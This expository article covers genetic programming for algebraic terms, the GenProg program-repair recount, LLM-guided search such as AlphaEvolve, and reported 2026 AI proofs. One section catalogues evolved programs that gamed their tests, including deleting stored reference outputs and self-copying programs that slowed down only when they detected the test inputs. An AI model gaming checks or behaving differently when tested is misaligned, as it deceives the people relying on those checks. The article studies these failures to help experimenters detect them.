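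| Algebra | Population | Generation of success | Candidates | Operations in the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1,000 | 3,210 | 3 million | 39 |
| A2 | 2,000 | 59,523 | 119 million | 51 |
| A3 | 90,000 | 34 | 3 million | 20 |
| A4 | 3,000 | 35,039 | 105 million | 68 |
| A5 | 70,000 | 49 | 3 million | 33 |

There are about 7.6 trillion operations with three inputs on three elements, so even the longest of these runs was short by comparison. But the table leaves out the group's failed runs, and the group didn't compare the variants systematically, so the results don't show how reliable the method was or which changes helped.

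### Compared with trying every term

One older method lists terms from the shortest upwards and tests each. Spector's group estimated how long this would take if every possible operation were equally likely to turn up:

| Elements | Term | Trying every term | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mal'cev | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| 3 | Majority | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| 3 | Discriminator | 1 month | 5 minutes |
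| 4 | Mal'cev | 1,000 years | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Majority | 10 billion years | 2 hours |
| 4 | Discriminator | 10²⁴ years | Not found |

The estimates are rough, but one experiment suggests that they don't overstate evolution's advantage over random search. The group generated 22 billion random terms for A1 and found 64 Mal'cev terms, or about one in 340 million, compared with the estimated one in 14 million. An evolutionary run found one after 840,000 candidates.

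Trying every term does have the advantage that the first success is as short as possible. On A1, this search found exactly two shortest Mal'cev terms, each with 11 operations. The evolved term had 12, and a separate run produced one with 24.

### Compared with the general construction

The other older method is a construction that Clark and three other algebraists had recently developed. It starts from a few small terms, which a program can find almost instantly for algebras of this size, and combines them by a fixed recipe into a term for any operation on any primal algebra. It always works, but the terms are enormous. For A1, the numbers of operations are:

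| Term | General construction | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Mal'cev | 10,060,219 | 12 |
| Majority | 6,847,499 | 49 |
| Discriminator | 12,575,109 | 39 |

*Evolution of algebraic terms 2* (Clark, Keijzer and Spector, 2016) instead puts the constructed discriminator term at over 10¹⁸ variables, probably because it uses a general estimate rather than a count from particular starting terms.

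The work won gold in the 2008 awards for human-competitive results, and Spector and colleagues called it "human-WHOMPING" in their slides for the competition. The numbers are impressive, but they come from comparing evolution with a method that was not designed to produce short terms. The construction also repeats the same parts many times, and naming those parts allows a compact description of the whole term, much as lemmas shortened Wolfram's proof of commutativity.

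The construction and the evolved terms have different uses. An algebraist who wants to prove something about all primal algebras needs the construction, because it covers every case and comes with a proof. The 39-operation term is a discriminator for A1, and the group had to start a new search for A2. But a person can write the short term down and check it on 27 inputs. It could also be the plan for an electronic circuit with one gate for each operation, which would need 39 gates instead of 12 million. Clark (2013) points out in *Evolution of Algebraic Terms 1* that terms describe circuits in this way, including circuits whose signals have more than two values.

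### Reading an evolved term

An evolved term can be partly understandable. The four-element algebra in the experiments, B1, has this table:

| | 0 on the right | 1 on the right | 2 on the right | 3 on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 on the left** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **1 on the left** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **2 on the left** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **3 on the left** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

PushGP found a Mal'cev term for it with 18 operations. One block of seven operations appears twice. With w for that block, the term is

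(z·(w·y))·(w·x), where w = ((x·x)·((((y·y)·x)·x)·x))·y

A Mal'cev term must give z when x and y are equal. In that case w·y and w·x are the same element, so the term multiplies z on the right by that element twice. The element is 2 when x is 2, and 1 when x is 0, 1 or 3. Multiplying on the right by 1 swaps 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, as the column for 1 shows, and multiplying on the right by 2 swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Doing either swap twice restores z.

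An algebraist might well have thought of this trick, but it explains only half of what the term does. The term also gives x when y and z are equal, as it must, but no similar reason is apparent, so the reader has to work through the remaining twelve cases. The trick also depends on two columns of B1 that happen to be swaps, so it doesn't help with algebras without them.

### Why evolution works on most tables

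According to Clark, the search succeeded because many multiplication tables can cancel the effect of a mutation. In A1, for example, 1·1 and 2·1 are both 0. If a mutation deep inside a term changes a value from 1 to 2, and the next step multiplies that value by 1 on the right, the result is still 0. The deeper the mutation, the more steps there are at which its effect can disappear. Deep mutations therefore tend to alter only a few of the term's values, so a good candidate can change a little without losing most of its score.

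Clark calls an algebra "term continuous" if the average effect of a random mutation shrinks to zero as the terms get taller. He proved that two conditions on the algebra's table together guarantee this. One is easy to test by hand, and A1 and B1 satisfy it. He could check the other only by calculating how often large random terms take each value, and based on those calculations, most algebras appear to satisfy it.

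If no row or column of an algebra's table contains the same element twice, as in a solved sudoku, then a·c and b·c differ whenever a and b do, so changing one value in a calculation always changes the result. Clark proved that such tables, known as quasigroups, are never term continuous if they have more than one element. He gives a primal example with five elements, so a term exists for every operation, but the small improvements that evolution relies on are missing. Changing a single entry of that table from 1 to 2 makes it pass the first test.

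### A method after all

Studying how the search worked led to a method that carries over from one algebra to the next, although the evolved terms did not. Clark and colleagues call their version the Deep Drilling Algorithm, and it builds a single term without using a population.

Clark and Spector describe a closely related procedure. To find a term for some wanted operation, it proceeds as follows:

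1. Pick a short random term u and assume that the answer has the form u·♦, where ♦ is a blank. (The blank may also go on the left.)
2. For each input, look up which values of the blank would give the wanted result. In A1, if u is 1 and the wanted result is 0, the blank can be 1 or 2. If the wanted result is 2, nothing works, because the row for 1 contains no 2. In that case, discard u and pick another.
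3. Once every input has at least one acceptable value, treat the blank as a new problem and repeat. The new problem is often easier, because some inputs now allow several values.
4. Stop when a very short term, such as x or y·z, fills the blank correctly.

Clark and Spector prove that on a primal algebra the new problem always has a solution, so no choice the procedure makes can rule one out. They also prove that if the algebra is term continuous, most large terms with one blank have the same values whatever fills it. With three variables, the share is at least three quarters in the limit. If the procedure keeps going, it should therefore reach a point where anything fills the blank correctly. They admit that this "falls short of a theorem", because they don't know how often the procedure produces such terms. In a quasigroup, step 2 always leaves exactly one acceptable value, so later steps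 never allow more.

The procedure was tested on ten random four-element tables, with five runs on each. It succeeded on every run for six of the tables, taking 6.5 seconds on average, but never succeeded on the other four, even when left running for an hour. One of the four tables it failed on contains a two-element quasigroup. For one of the six it succeeded on, it also found a discriminator term in 1.3 seconds, which the 2008 search had not done for any four-element algebra.

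The Deep Drilling Algorithm went further, to a five-element table that Clark had filled with the digits of π, each reduced to its remainder after division by 5. Two elements of this algebra equal their own squares (1·1 = 1 and 2·2 = 2), so a term whose inputs are all 1 must give 1, and likewise for 2. By a known theorem, finding a discriminator term would complete the proof that the algebra can express every operation that respects this restriction. The program found one in 12.74 seconds.

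That term contains 1,617 variables and fills several pages. The term for the four-element table contains 492 variables, while the evolved discriminator for A1 has 40. The algebras are different sizes, so the comparison is not a fair test, but the new method seems to gain its speed and generality partly by producing longer terms.

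## Evolved programs that pass the tests without doing the job

Spector's group could test a discriminator term on every possible input, but most software accepts far more inputs than anyone can test. If the fitness function is a set of tests, a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. This has happened often in automatic program repair, where a computer searches for a change that removes a bug.

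### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg, the best-known system of this kind, appeared in 2009 and repairs programs written in C. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective by its developers. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests. Most of the tests already pass and cover behavior the program should keep, while at least one fails because of the bug.

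According to *ARJA* (2017), which presents a similar system for Java, GenProg can delete a statement, replace it with another, or insert another in front of it. It copies new statements from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that the code needed for a repair is usually already there. In later versions each candidate is a list of edits, and crossover combines the edits of two parents. The fitness function counts how many tests the edited program passes.

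One of GenProg's first subjects was a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b:

1. If a is 0, print b.
2. While b is greater than 0, subtract b from a if a is larger, and otherwise subtract a from b.
3. Print a.
4. Stop.

The program correctly prints 4 for 12 and 8, but for 0 and 5 it prints 5 and then subtracts 0 from 5 forever. Copying "stop" into step 1, right after "print b", repairs it. With "stop" copied between steps 1 and 2 instead, the program also passes a test with 0 and 5, but it prints nothing for 12 and 8. The tests that the original program passed should reject this second patch, provided one of them covers such a case.

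### When the tests left something out

Another early subject for GenProg was a small web server with five tests and a bug that let attackers take control through POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. Weimer (2013) recalls in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests. With a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

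*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they didn't work. One of them had deleted the stored files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score. In a third project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor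 time.

The tests for the programming language PHP had less obvious flaws. When a program ends, the operating system reports both the result it returned and whether it crashed. GenProg's test software checked only the result, so a crash could count as a pass. PHP's own test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP could also break the script that should have detected the damage.

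Some odd results did not improve a score. Weimer also mentions programs that emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers they were using, suspected them of sending spam. This seems to have been a side effect of random edits. For the results that did improve a score, he suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program prints no error messages, so it would pass a test that only checks that there are none.

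### Two bugs out of 105

Anecdotes don't show how common such results are. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at a cost of $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded all the patches and checked them:

| | Patches | Bugs |
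|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the right output on GenProg's own tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The 304 patches that failed GenProg's own tests were all for two programs, PHP and the image library libtiff. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, regardless of what it had done to the image.

Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to a single deletion, or to making the program stop or leave a function early. Typically, only one test used the feature containing the bug, so removing the feature was enough to pass. Some of these patches did harm. One removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and reopened a vulnerability that let attackers run their own code.

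Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality and uses no evolution. It tried fewer than 1,700 changes per bug, and found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three. So on these bugs GenProg's search had no advantage over plain deletion. Deletion is sometimes the right fix, since the programs' own developers had also just deleted a statement for two of the three bugs that Kali fixed correctly.

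Better tests did not help GenProg fix more bugs. When Qi and colleagues reran it with corrected test software and extra tests that exposed the bad patches, it produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those bugs, it produced none.

They give two possible reasons. First, GenProg's three kinds of edit could rarely produce a correct patch. A later system with a wider choice of edits could in principle reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could do so for only three of those 20. Second, the score gave the search little guidance. Usually only one test failed at the start, so the faulty program scored just one point less than a repaired one. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) similarly notes that tests can rate a partly correct patch as no better than a useless one. The total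 error in the first section's formula example guided the search better because it fell gradually as the formulas improved.

### How GenProg's developers responded

The retrospective by Le Goues and colleagues defends GenProg against the general criticism, though it doesn't discuss the recount. They accept that tests are always incomplete, but think that comparing every patch with the developers' own is probably too strict, since a bug can have many good repairs. For example, GenProg removed a faulty loop from OpenLDAP, a directory server. The patched program could no longer handle request tags above 127, but OpenLDAP only has 30 tags, so it behaves exactly as it would with the official repair.

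On one web server, a GenProg patch closed a security hole but could disable part of a text-replacement function. In a replay of 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share with a different result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If no programmer is available and the hole is serious, a patch like this may well be worth having.

These examples show that deleting something can be acceptable, but they don't justify most of the 55 repairs. For every incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) attributes the gap between 55 and 2 to vaguely specified bugs and a possibly subjective idea of correctness. That can explain only the drop from 18 to 2, because the patches for the other 37 bugs failed the tests that GenProg was supposed to have run. The same paper reports that a Java version of GenProg correctly repaired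 5 of 224 bugs, including four that no other tool in the study could fix, and concludes that the basic idea is sound as one part of a larger tool.

Martin Rinard, who took part in the recount, complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM that GenProg's developers had known about the errors since autumn 2014 but had not corrected their websites. He added that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program does. But the recount was possible only because the developers had published their patches and test software.

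One of them, Claire Le Goues, also worked with Smith, Barr and colleagues on *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a critical study of repair tools. It judged patches by a second set of tests that the tools had not used. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. The study also found that novice programmers wrote patches that fitted the tests too closely, and that the tools did no worse than these novices, so people too can pass the tests without fixing the bug.

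### An unfamiliar solution or a gamed test

A program that exploits its test, as in the empty list story, gets a high score without doing the job, whereas an unfamiliar solution does the job in a way that nobody expected. People often tell stories of both together because both surprised the experimenters. Experimenters can distinguish them by describing the job without mentioning the score, then trying the program on cases that the score left out.

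Babak Hodjat's multiplexer is a good example. A multiplexer passes on one of several input signals, and further inputs determine which one. Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules that seemed too small to do this, so the experimenters suspected an error in the scoring and tested every possible case. The rules were right every time. They relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, which made some of the usual conditions unnecessary. (If software stops at the first rule that applies, for example, a later rule needn't repeat that the earlier ones did not.)

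Here is how some other incidents from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* come out:

| Task | What evolved | Did it do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | An empty list every time | No |
| Match the stored output | A program that deleted the stored output | No |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed | No |
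| Brake a landing aircraft gently | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | No |
| Learn which foods are poisonous | Eating every second item, because food and poison alternated | No |
| Walk without the feet touching the ground | A robot that turned over and walked on its elbows | Yes |
| Drive towards a light | A robot that spun its way there, and coped better with hardware differences than the textbook design | Yes |

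The evolved radio also belongs with the gamed tests, since its task was to oscillate and it only amplified somebody else's signal.

Selection alone can produce programs that seem to deceive a test deliberately. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from getting faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that did the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time, so some of them got through. In both cases, Ofria removed the fast mutants that the test detected, and the ones it missed were left to multiply.

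Whether a program did the job sometimes depends on how the job is described. The collection counts as legitimate a program that followed a trail of food and counted its steps to stop exactly at the end, which it could not sense. This was clever if the job was to follow that one trail, but a fixed count would presumably fail on a longer trail if the job was to follow trails in general. An evolved lens system met its formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had written down a limit on thickness.

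### Why evolved programs fill up with useless code

Evolved programs that do their job are often hard to read because of bloat, the growth of code that has no effect. The formula (x + 1) + x·x from the first section has seven symbols, counting variables, numbers and operations, and changing almost any of them alters its values. Adding (x − x)·T, where T is any formula with 88 symbols, leaves the values the same because x − x is zero. The new formula has 100 symbols, so a mutation at a random place has an 88% chance of falling inside T, where it does no harm.

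The long formula scores no better than the short one, but its children are more likely to keep the parent's score. Most changes to working code make it worse, so over many generations the descendants of long programs tend to do better. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this explanation to Andrew Singleton.

An experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) supports the idea that unused code can help an evolved program by drawing mutations away from the part that runs. When each program could undergo only one mutation, longer programs did better, even though the part that ran was identical. When every instruction had its own chance of mutating, extra length gave no advantage, because it no longer made mutations in the running part less likely.

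Protection may not fully explain bloat. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* points out that there is a shortest way to write any program but no longest way, so when a search wanders among equally good programs, they have more room to grow than to shrink. It also mentions that growth might be a mechanical effect of evolution. But according to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett found that programs grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat at all when selection ignored fitness. Selection therefore plays some part, whether or not protection is the reason.

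Bloat also slows further progress, because mutations that land in inactive code can neither harm nor improve the program. Selection favours programs whose behaviour survives copying unchanged, as well as the better programs the experimenter wants.

### Evolved code and code from language models

*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania et al., 2021) was the first study to compare evolved programs with programs written by a language model. GitHub Copilot and genetic programming performed about equally well on standard programming problems. But genetic programming took too long, usually needed many worked examples, and often produced code that was "bloated and difficult to understand".

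Copilot had an advantage, because it received a description of each task while genetic programming had only examples of inputs and outputs. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, separated the two kinds of information. They gave 25 tasks to PushGP, the system that also evolved some of the algebra terms, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 100 attempts each. An attempt succeeded only if the program was right on all 200 examples it had been given and on 2,000 new ones, which makes it hard to succeed by fitting the examples alone. Here are the successes per 100 attempts on six of the tasks:

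| Task | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| **Tasks solved at least once, out of 25** | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

The description of Middle Character asks for the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. This is practically the program itself, and GPT-4o almost never failed when given it. Given only examples, GPT-4o usually failed, while PushGP succeeded three times out of four. Between them, PushGP and GPT-4o (given both descriptions and examples) solved 23 tasks.

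PushGP's total of 17 slightly overstates its ability, because it solved four of those tasks in only one of 100 runs. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and language models have become much better at programming since, so the totals are weak evidence of the gap today.

Hernandez and colleagues did not measure readability, though they note that the earlier comparisons found Copilot's programs more user-friendly. Readability also makes it easier to catch programs that pass tests without doing the job. A one-line program that returns an empty list is easy to spot, but some of GenProg's patches looked complicated, and it took the 2015 recount to show that nearly all the passing ones amounted to a single deletion.

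## Proofs and programs from AI trained on human work

PushGP built its programs from random pieces, whereas GPT-4o had trained on vast amounts of human-written code and prose. Programs written by language models usually look familiar, as one might expect when the models have so many human examples to draw on. But researchers have put language models inside evolutionary searches, and in 2026 models proved theorems in ways that experts found anything from pleasing to repulsive.

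### Mutation by language model

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It keeps the loop of genetic programming, but a language model takes over from random mutation and crossover. Novikov and colleagues, who built it, describe roughly this procedure:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring program. (Genetic programming usually starts from random trees.)
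2. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, and a language model replies with an edit to the parent. (Genetic programming would swap or replace a random branch.)
4. The scoring program tests the edited version.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the loop repeats.

Unlike a random mutation, an edit from a model trained on millions of programs tends to be one that a programmer might try. The prompt can also describe the problem in words, so the search has more than the score to guide it, though the score still determines which programs survive. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AlphaEvolve worked better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and that nobody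 knows why.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that evolves programs to rate how interesting a mathematical concept is. Periodically, a language model extracts useful subroutines from the best programs and adds them to a library that later programs can use, much as proofs use lemmas. This step makes the evolved code easier to read. However, the experiment could not have revealed a non-human taste in mathematics, because a program's fitness depended on how many well-known human concepts it helped to rediscover.

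### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses complex numbers to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) in 48 multiplications. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the products. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

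Smaller numbers were already known for easier versions of the problem. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it relies on x·y being equal to y·x. This holds for numbers but not for blocks of a matrix, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to a large matrix. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Soon after AlphaEvolve was announced, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed its method into one that still takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

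AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods numerically. The program starts from random coefficients, adjusts them to reduce the error, and pushes them towards whole and half numbers. An engineer can read the program, but its output is a long table of coefficients. Anyone can confirm that the table works by multiplying out the brackets, without learning why 48 products are enough. Strassen's seven products are only a little easier to understand, since students usually learn them as a trick.

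AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues preferred this rule to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers could understand the rule, debug it and predict what it would do.

Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues, who included Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it obtained so many.

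The search still exploited its score when it used a language model. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, their paper on the 67 problems, Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues warn about gaps in scoring programs. One kind appears when a condition has to hold everywhere but the program tests it only at certain points, as with the five data points in the first section.

### Valid steps without a story

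A proof checker leaves no such gap, so the interesting differences are in how machine proofs read. In early 2026, a project called First Proof gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had finished but not published. The systems produced valid proofs for about seven, according to *Beauty Is a Trap?*, the physicist Orzel's account of a lecture by Nikhil Srivastava, who had contributed one of the problems.

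Srivastava accepted the machine's proof of his own problem as correct, but said that it "repulsed" him. The proof he wrote with his students makes one large jump, restating the problem in terms of a different kind of object, and from there each step seems inevitable. The steps in the machine's proof made him think, in Orzel's paraphrase, "Yes, you can do that, but why?" Ganesalingam and Gowers had also found no clear reason for the steps in EQP's proof of the Robbins theorem, though Srivastava could at least follow the individual steps in the proof he read. He was also comparing the machine's proof with his own, so this was hardly a neutral test.

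Srivastava preferred a proof that solved a Paul Erdős problem about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Liam Price, an amateur, obtained it by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Srivastava thinks this proof has the right kind of narrative. There were two obvious ways to begin. Mathematicians had been drawn to the one that leads to some attractive tricks, while the model took the other and worked through unglamorous calculations.

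In a post that Nature quotes, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared an AI proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". If he is right, a proof can be unlike what people produce without being hard for them to understand.

### A new construction for unique games

The proofs of autumn 2026 solved much more famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, where each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point forces the colours of all the points connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the puzzle becomes intractable once a few rules have to be broken.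 He proposed that it is NP-hard even to tell networks where nearly all the rules can hold from networks where hardly any can, which means this is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with a lot of "name dropping" of earlier work. She thought much of it was unclear or made no sense, but that it also contained a completely new construction. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published these first reactions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) adds that almost all of the new proofs had apparently not yet been understood by any human.

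Some of her complaints are about the writing and others are about the construction. Bad writing is fairly easy to fix. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, agreed that even experts found most of the October papers hard to read, but his co-blogger Lance Fortnow had already got a better version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite it. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. A rewrite can explain what the new construction does, but someone would still have to explain why anyone would think of it. On this evidence, the Unique Games proof is the best candidate among the recent proofs for one unlike what people produce.

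The first machine proof of a theorem need not be the only one, and there may also be a more natural proof. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, also known as VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is computed from a table of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. It states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the exponent in Anthropic's lower bound grows like (log n)^(4/3) and the one in OpenAI's like (log n)^(5/4), so the two arguments must differ somewhere.

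### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and of a more general version. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean. An attempt to write it out in ordinary mathematical language had passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

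The Association for Human Mathematics objected in *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could claim to understand such a document, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities then confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library, a statement experts had vetted earlier. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. The objection about certainty was mostly answered within a day, but the one about understanding is harder to answer.

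Most of the code is less alien than its length suggests. The final argument is only 6.6% of the total, according to the Chinese technology report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including many established theories that a textbook would simply cite but that nobody had yet written in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

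People also contributed to the search. Torres notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

Humans also write long attempted proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

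### How a ceiling on the primes rules out a zero

The zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, control how irregularly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have real part ½. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into an arithmetic step, an analytic step and a short closing step. A simplified version of the analytic step shows how the argument works.

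G(y) is a sum minus its smooth trend. The sum runs over every prime power n up to y (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on), and each term is y/n − 1 times the logarithm of the prime that n is a power of. The trend is y·log y − 1.577·y. For y = 10, the sum is 9.11 and the trend is 7.25, so G(10) = 1.86.

In general, G(y) is a constant, about 1.84, plus one wave for each zero. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like y^β. If the hypothesis is true, all these waves grow like √y, and G(1,000,000) is within about 46 of the constant. A zero with real part 0.6 would contribute a wave that eventually becomes much larger than the others.

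To rule out such a zero, it is enough to put a ceiling on G. No floor is necessary, because a wave that went far down would also have to go far up. Here is the argument in outline:

1. Suppose that G(y) is never above y^θ for large y, where θ is a number between ½ and 1. Then y^θ − G(y) is never negative there.
2. Multiply this difference by y^(−s−1) and integrate over all y from 1 upwards. The result, known as a Mellin transform, depends on the complex number s. It becomes infinite as s approaches a zero to the right of θ.
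3. Because the difference is never negative, the integral at a complex s can be no larger than the integral at the real part of s, give or take a finite amount from small y. So if the integral becomes infinite near a zero, it must also become infinite somewhere on the real line to the right of θ.
4. The zeta function has no real zeros there, and nothing else makes the integral infinite. So there can be no zero to the right of θ.

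If this works for every θ above ½, no zero lies to the right of ½, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

The upper bound in the actual proof holds only for y between Y and Y^(3/2), for certain arbitrarily large values of Y. Differentiating the integral k times solves this problem because it multiplies the integrand by a power of log y, and for large k nearly all the weight falls within a single range of this kind.

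Mathematicians would recognize all of this reasoning. Edmund Landau used the idea in step 3 in 1905, and a graduate student could follow the rest. The hard part is the arithmetic step, which has to establish the ceiling. It uses chains of about √x theta lifts, where x is the point at which the ceiling has to hold. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Specialists have barely begun to study whether a person would have thought of linking so many together.

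The attempts to explain the proof are all incomplete at the arithmetic step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces this step to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but does not derive the arithmetic bound.

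### How quickly people absorbed the proofs

Experts now understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that an AI system found in early November. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. The conjecture is that if a polynomial in yes-or-no variables has a low degree, stays between 0 and 1, and varies a fair amount, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on its value. This implies that quantum computers can't have a very large advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

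The older provers' results make a useful comparison:

| Theorem | Machine proof | What people had done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Robbins algebras are Boolean | October 1996 | Reworked it by hand in 1998 |
| Wolfram's axiom | January 2000 | Still had no explanation in 2025 |
| Two-colour Pythagorean triples | May 2016 | Checked it by computer; a model found a short proof by another route in 2026 |
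| Unique Games Conjecture | October 2026 | Got a better-written version from Claude within two weeks |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | November 2026 | Understood it within the month |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Explained the analytic step within two weeks, but not the arithmetic one |

On this very small sample, people seem to absorb language models' proofs faster than they absorbed those of the older provers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because readers now have models to help them and many more people are trying. Still, the models' proofs have an advantage over EQP's because they use concepts with names and a literature, such as a theta lift or a polynomial's degree, so a specialist knows where to look. EQP's proof used the term n(n(3x) + x), which no one understood until a person worked out that it was a zero.

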